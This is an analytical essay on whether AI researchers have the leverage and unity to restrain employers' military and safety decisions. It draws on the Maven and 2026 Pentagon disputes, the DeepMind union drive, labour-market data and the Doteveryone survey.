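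Organising had also become harder. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, said Google responded to that protest by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Some channels survived, and in February 2026 Turner posted a message in a DeepMind discussion group against unrestricted military use. More than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He wrote to them privately, and within a day or two about 250 people had signed a petition to Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. But according to The Next Web, a third of those who signed the April letter asked to remain anonymous for fear of retaliation. They had some reason to worry, since Google had dismissed about 50 employees in 2024 after sit-ins against Nimbus.

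The change outside Google was probably more important. In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use" terms. When Anthropic kept its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered defence contractors to stop using its products. Pichai had seen how the Pentagon treated a company that refused, and he could point to competitors that had already agreed. In 2018 refusing had meant giving up a small contract, though leaked emails suggest that managers had hoped it would lead to much larger ones.

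So many conditions changed between the two protests that nobody can say how much each contributed to the different outcomes. Quite possibly, 4,000 signatures would also have failed in 2026. The weaker job market for technology workers probably hurt the later protest, but a company facing a government threat and the loss of a large market might well have signed the contract even if its engineers had been as hard to replace as before.

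### Did employees have a veto?

In his appendix, Belfield counts employees as a third veto player in American military AI, alongside the government and company managers. He thought the players' positions were far apart and the employees reasonably united. He expected this to last, although he noted that the Pentagon's proposed ethics principles might bring the players closer together.

The model was already doubtful in 2018. Google's employees did not consent to Maven, and the Pentagon gave the work to Palantir. Google's managers could have renewed the contract but chose not to. In 2026 they faced similar objections and signed a Pentagon contract anyway, which they could not have done if they had needed the employees' agreement.

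The veto player model could still fit the events of 2026 if employees are counted as agreeing because almost all of them kept working. Belfield's definition gives this reading some support, since a group acting as a veto player decides by majority. By the same standard, though, the employees may never have vetoed anything, because fewer than one in twenty signed the Maven letter. Belfield writes that many employees, "perhaps most", opposed unproblematic collaboration on military AI, but he cites no survey.

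A DeepMind researcher gave a better description of employees' leverage in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). The researcher said this leverage had never been very direct and consisted of pointing out a problem and making a project harder to pursue until it was no longer worthwhile. On this view, Google gives up a contract when the protest harms it more than losing the contract and facing any penalty for refusing would. The same protest can therefore succeed against a small contract and fail against a large one, which fits what happened in 2018 and 2026.

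Protest can also create risks for the customer, which Belfield's model leaves out. According to New York Times reporting that Turner quotes, some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google in March 2026 because it had abandoned Maven, and they worried that it might sign a contract and then withdraw again. Belfield had suggested that the protest might "lastingly" complicate relations between the military and technology firms. Eight years after the protest, it still did, although not enough to prevent the 2026 contract.

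Some DeepMind employees in London are seeking more formal power through a union. In May 2026, 98% of the Communication Workers Union's members there backed a bid for recognition, though the wider staff had not voted. The members want Google to restore its 2018 weapons pledge, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), citing a WIRED article, reports that after talks with Google failed, the union and its partner Unite applied on 12 November to the UK's Central Arbitration Committee, which can order a ballot. Google said it had acted in good faith and respected employees' right to decide. By 1 December organisers were preparing for a vote among about 1,200 staff, according to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026).

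The rules on unions have changed in the employees' favour, as Belfield thought they might. Stan (2026) reports in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that a new British law gives unions a right to enter workplaces, and that Google has agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices. But when the committee imposes recognition, British law only requires the employer to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, so Google could lawfully refuse to discuss its military contracts even if the employees win their ballot.

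## Whether AI researchers would stay scarce and united

Belfield left open whether demand for AI specialists would keep exceeding supply and whether the AI community would stay united. His explanation depends on both conditions. Scarce researchers can hurt an employer by leaving, but the employer can absorb the resignations if only a few of them care about an issue. Even if researchers agree with one another, threatening to leave gives them little leverage when they are easy to replace.

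### Counting the talent pool

Belfield cites one estimate of 22,400 to 36,500 AI specialists worldwide, from the Canadian company Element AI, and another of 300,000, from the research institute of the Chinese technology company Tencent. The estimates differ mostly because they count different people as specialists. Element AI's lower number covers people who published at 21 leading AI conferences in 2018, and its higher number covers people whose LinkedIn profiles presented them as AI specialists. Tencent included practitioners throughout industry and about 100,000 people in universities. Belfield notes that the estimates vary widely but doesn't say which one his argument depends on.

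How easily a company can replace researchers who threaten to leave depends on the work they do. If it loses an engineer who maintains its recommendation software, it can recruit from a pool close to Tencent's figure of 300,000. Far fewer people could replace the person who directs the training of a leading language model. In 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a report on the Chinese job market, a headhunter says that about 200 people in China can lead large-scale pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building such a model. Headhunters profit when researchers seem scarce, but a recruiter at ByteDance told the same outlet that the company's 2024 list of core researchers to pursue had only a few hundred names.

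Belfield took high pay as evidence that demand for AI researchers exceeded supply. According to a New York Times article he cites, specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and shares in 2018. He expected supply to grow, since the UK was funding 1,000 doctorates, American computer science enrolments were rising at every level, and many people were learning the subject online. More graduates would make each worker easier to replace unless demand grew at least as fast. He thought demand might keep up, because more data and computing power could make machine learning useful in more industries.

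### Pay and hiring up to 2026

Most students who began a doctorate when Belfield was writing have now finished, and the field has grown. NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, received about 6,700 papers in 2019 and more than 21,000 in 2025. Pay rose anyway, so demand for the most sought-after skills must have grown faster than supply.

OpenAI's British subsidiary spent £258 million on an average of 110 staff in 2025, or about £2.3 million each, according to Ingham (2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). That was up from £1.1 million each the year before (BriefTea, *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*). Anthropic's staff cost it more than $100,000 per person per month, according to Hale (2026, *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*). These averages cover all staff, not just researchers, and a rising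 share price can raise the cost of share awards even when the labour market has not changed.

Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars for the very top AI researchers. Some of the famous figures are disputed. 宁 (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, reports that Sam Altman and an Anthropic co-founder both said Meta was making enormous offers to researchers in 2025, but that a Meta spokesman denied anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus.

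In China, pay increases have reached junior staff. An ordinary researcher at a large company now expects at least 2 million yuan a year (about $280,000), twice the previous year's figure, according to 智能涌现. Doctoral interns in core areas can earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day, compared with an average of 10,000 yuan a month two years earlier. American technology workers in general have had a harder time. A former Google engineer who resigned over Project Maven told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened employees' position. Belfield's "AI community" includes people in both situations, so a single conclusion about scarcity would be misleading.

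Researchers also still move easily between employers. According to figures that 宁 cites, Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, while Anthropic's pool of researchers grew by about 150%. 宁 argues that companies base top salaries on what they would lose if a competitor hired the researcher. Companies pay this premium only for whichever job is currently the bottleneck, and only while they have cash. The four largest cloud companies plan to spend more than $700 billion on data centres and chips in 2026, and Amazon's investment is about to exceed the cash its operations bring in. A funding squeeze could therefore end the premium even if no more graduates entered the market.

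A researcher's threat to leave may be most effective when a competitor would hire her. If so, protest is harder when she objects to terms that nearly every leading laboratory has accepted, such as the Pentagon's in 2026. She has few other places to work, and her employer loses less if she leaves the industry altogether.

Large unvested share awards also weaken workers' bargaining power by making a dispute more costly, since employees who leave before their shares vest usually forfeit them. About two-thirds of OpenAI's British staff costs went on shares. Wealthy employees can afford to resign, but they may lose a great deal by doing so this year. Shares can also bring votes. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's October share-sale filing, Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the trust meant to keep the company to its mission.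 Employees need the founders' agreement to use that power, so it would not help them in a dispute with the founders.

### When AI does the work

Belfield expected staff to become easier to replace if companies moved from research to routine implementation, which requires less skill. He did not consider that AI might do the work itself. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research.

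AI agents may weaken employees' bargaining power by changing the technology of production, one of the factors Dau-Schmidt and Ellis identify. Workers are strong when a firm cannot run with only a few staff, and a laboratory whose AI agents write and test the code can run with far fewer people than before. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that automation was reducing headcounts across the industry and had made it harder to organize the kind of resistance that ended Google's part in Maven. Fear of replacement may also discourage people from protesting, whether or not AI could do their jobs.

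So far, though, the leading laboratories do not seem to need fewer researchers. Anthropic more than doubled its research staff while AI was taking over much of its coding, which suggests that AI has mostly made researchers more productive and therefore more worth hiring. This could change quickly. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to build better AI. A company that succeeds at this may eventually need few researchers.

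The opposite argument is that automation concentrates leverage in a few people. When agents do the routine work, each decision left to humans directs far more computing power. 智能涌现 describes a "recipe" that experienced researchers carry in their heads: how large to make a model, how to mix the training data, and which approaches have already failed. One full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan, so a bad choice can cost more than several researchers' salaries. A researcher who leaves for a competitor also takes the recipe there.

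Curi found this kind of influence at OpenAI in autumn 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. The company also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an auditing bill in California. Employees say they helped to change the company's position. An OpenAI spokesperson said its policies came from what it was seeing in its own technology. Executives were also responding to safety incidents and a political backlash, so the researchers probably deserve only part of the credit.

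I would put more weight on concentration for now, but it helps a different kind of activism from the one Belfield described. A letter signed by thousands of engineers matters less if the company could manage without many of them, while a dozen researchers who know how to train the next model matter more, provided that they care about the issue. But managers could win over or dismiss such a small group one by one. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which Curi reads as a sign that the company's tolerance of dissent has limits. The concentration also may not last. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) reports that Lilian Weng, a prominent researcher, joined OpenAI in July to lead its work on AI that improves itself. If that work succeeds, it could remove the need for the researchers who now have the most influence.

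### The survey behind the 16% figure

Belfield's main numerical evidence of commitment is that 16% of people working in AI in the UK had left a company over products they felt might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. The figure comes from *People, Power and Technology* (Miller and Coldicutt, 2019), a report for the think tank Doteveryone. The polling company Ipsos Mori surveyed 1,010 UK technology workers online in February and March 2019. It asked whether they had seen decisions at work about a technology that they felt could have negative consequences for people or society, and asked those who said yes what they had done about it.

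| | All technology workers | AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| Saw such a decision | 28% | 59% |
| Left, among those who saw one | 18% | 27% |
| Left, among all workers in the group | 28% × 18% = 5% | 59% × 27% = 16% |
| Number surveyed | 1,010 | Not stated |

In the whole sample, 287 people had seen such a decision and 53 had left because of one. Miller and Coldicutt do not state how many of the 1,010 worked in AI, so the 16% may rest on very few people. If 100 did, the figure would represent 16 people, and sampling error would put the true share between about 10% and 24%. AI workers probably did leave more often than others, but the exact ratio is unreliable. Belfield does warn that the survey was small.

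The figure is also weak evidence about the campaigns he studied. Respondents' worries included addictive features, poor testing and job losses from automation, and a person who quietly changes jobs over an addictive app has not taken part in collective action. The survey reached only people who still had technology jobs, so it would have missed anyone who had left the industry in disgust.

Two other results, neither of which Belfield mentions, make it less clear that the community is committed. Among workers who reported their concerns, 93% of those in AI said the concerns had been resolved satisfactorily, compared with 79% of all technology workers. Raising concerns seems to have worked well for most AI workers who did it, at least on ordinary product decisions. In addition, 15% of AI workers named a lack of interest, their own or their colleagues', as the greatest barrier to considering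 the consequences of technology, nearly twice the share among all technology workers.

### What might hold the community together

Cohesion appears in both of Belfield's lists of conditions. He was hopeful about it because AI researchers had shared conferences and free publishing, and had already acted together over professional matters, such as by boycotting a new journal that charged for access. He thought university ethics courses might make newcomers more engaged, the Future of Life Institute could coordinate open letters, and the Tech Workers Coalition could spread organising methods. He also thought activism might become normal if it continued.

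His main doubt was whether a larger community, with many people who had not spent years at the same small conferences, would absorb the same norms. Anthropic shows how fast such growth can happen. If its research staff grew by 150% in a year, at least three-fifths of them had been there for less than a year, and 宁 gives their median time at the company as 0.8 years. 新智元 reports that Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has warned staff that more and more recruits come for the money instead of the mission. Newcomers might still adopt the company's values, but there are now fewer longer-serving staff per newcomer to pass them on.

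Belfield also worried that the network in favour of working with armed forces might become more united than its opponents. That network has since become richer. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026), in *The implicated scientist*, report that the potential value of the US Defense Department's AI spending rose from $269 million in 2022 to more than $4.3 billion in 2023. They urge researchers to refuse military funding, but their account suggests this will be hard as governments route more research money through defence budgets. Shared conferences do not necessarily help those who refuse, since researchers at Helsing, a German company that makes AI-enabled attack drones, also publish at the major AI conferences. Helsing's chief scientist used to help run Facebook's AI laboratory.

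Researchers were never united against all military work. In 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Respondents overwhelmingly opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons but objected much less to other military uses, especially logistics. The survey predates the recent contracts and the war in Ukraine, so opinion may have shifted. But even in 2019, the results gave little support to Belfield's suggestion that perhaps most employees opposed unproblematic collaboration with the military.

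Newspaper coverage suggests that collective action became less common after Belfield wrote. Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, found 153 actions by Google and Microsoft workers reported in US newspapers, which peaked in the late 2010s and then declined. Working conditions were the most common cause, at 28%, while Palestine and opposition to war together made up 14%. Abdalla warns that newspapers may simply have reported fewer protests, and also points to retaliation by companies. Reis partly bases her remark about declining resistance on this paper. But the count stops in March 2025, and there was much more collective action in 2026.

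### The disputes of 2026

The first big test was Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic went to court after the Pentagon blacklisted it, and some employees of its competitors took its side. Turner records in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, signed an amicus brief (an outsiders' submission to the court) supporting Anthropic. OpenAI had publicly backed Anthropic's limits before signing its own contract. Its employees objected, and at least one senior person resigned.

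A company's chief scientist rarely supports a competitor in court, and this support probably reflects real agreement across the laboratories about those two uses. But the agreement covered only narrow limits, since Anthropic was willing to do other military work. The signatories also risked less than they would have by confronting their own managers. Google signed its classified contract about a month later, and Turner asks why Dean did not take a firm stand. The researchers with the most bargaining power are often senior managers with other interests to protect.

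In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. The letter is good evidence that AI workers can still organise across companies, but weaker evidence of their bargaining power, because the signatories appealed to a government and did not threaten their employers. Some employees have gone further. Curi reports that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices, several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his criticism.

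Anthropic's response to demands for a slower pace has been mixed. In its share-sale filing, the company treated most of the idea as something the whole industry would have to do together, according to Mowshowitz. In November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Employees may have contributed to that decision, but nobody has shown how much.

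On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also objected that in February Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. A person could consistently support Anthropic against the Pentagon in spring and sign the statement in autumn, because the disputes concerned different conduct. Still, the statement set part of the community Belfield described against a laboratory where many of that community's safety researchers work.

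The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and ranged from safety researchers to "accelerationists", who want AI to advance faster. They could agree that Anthropic's conduct did not match its warnings. But Haas's definition of an epistemic community also requires a shared policy aim, which people who want to slow AI development and people who want to speed it up do not have.
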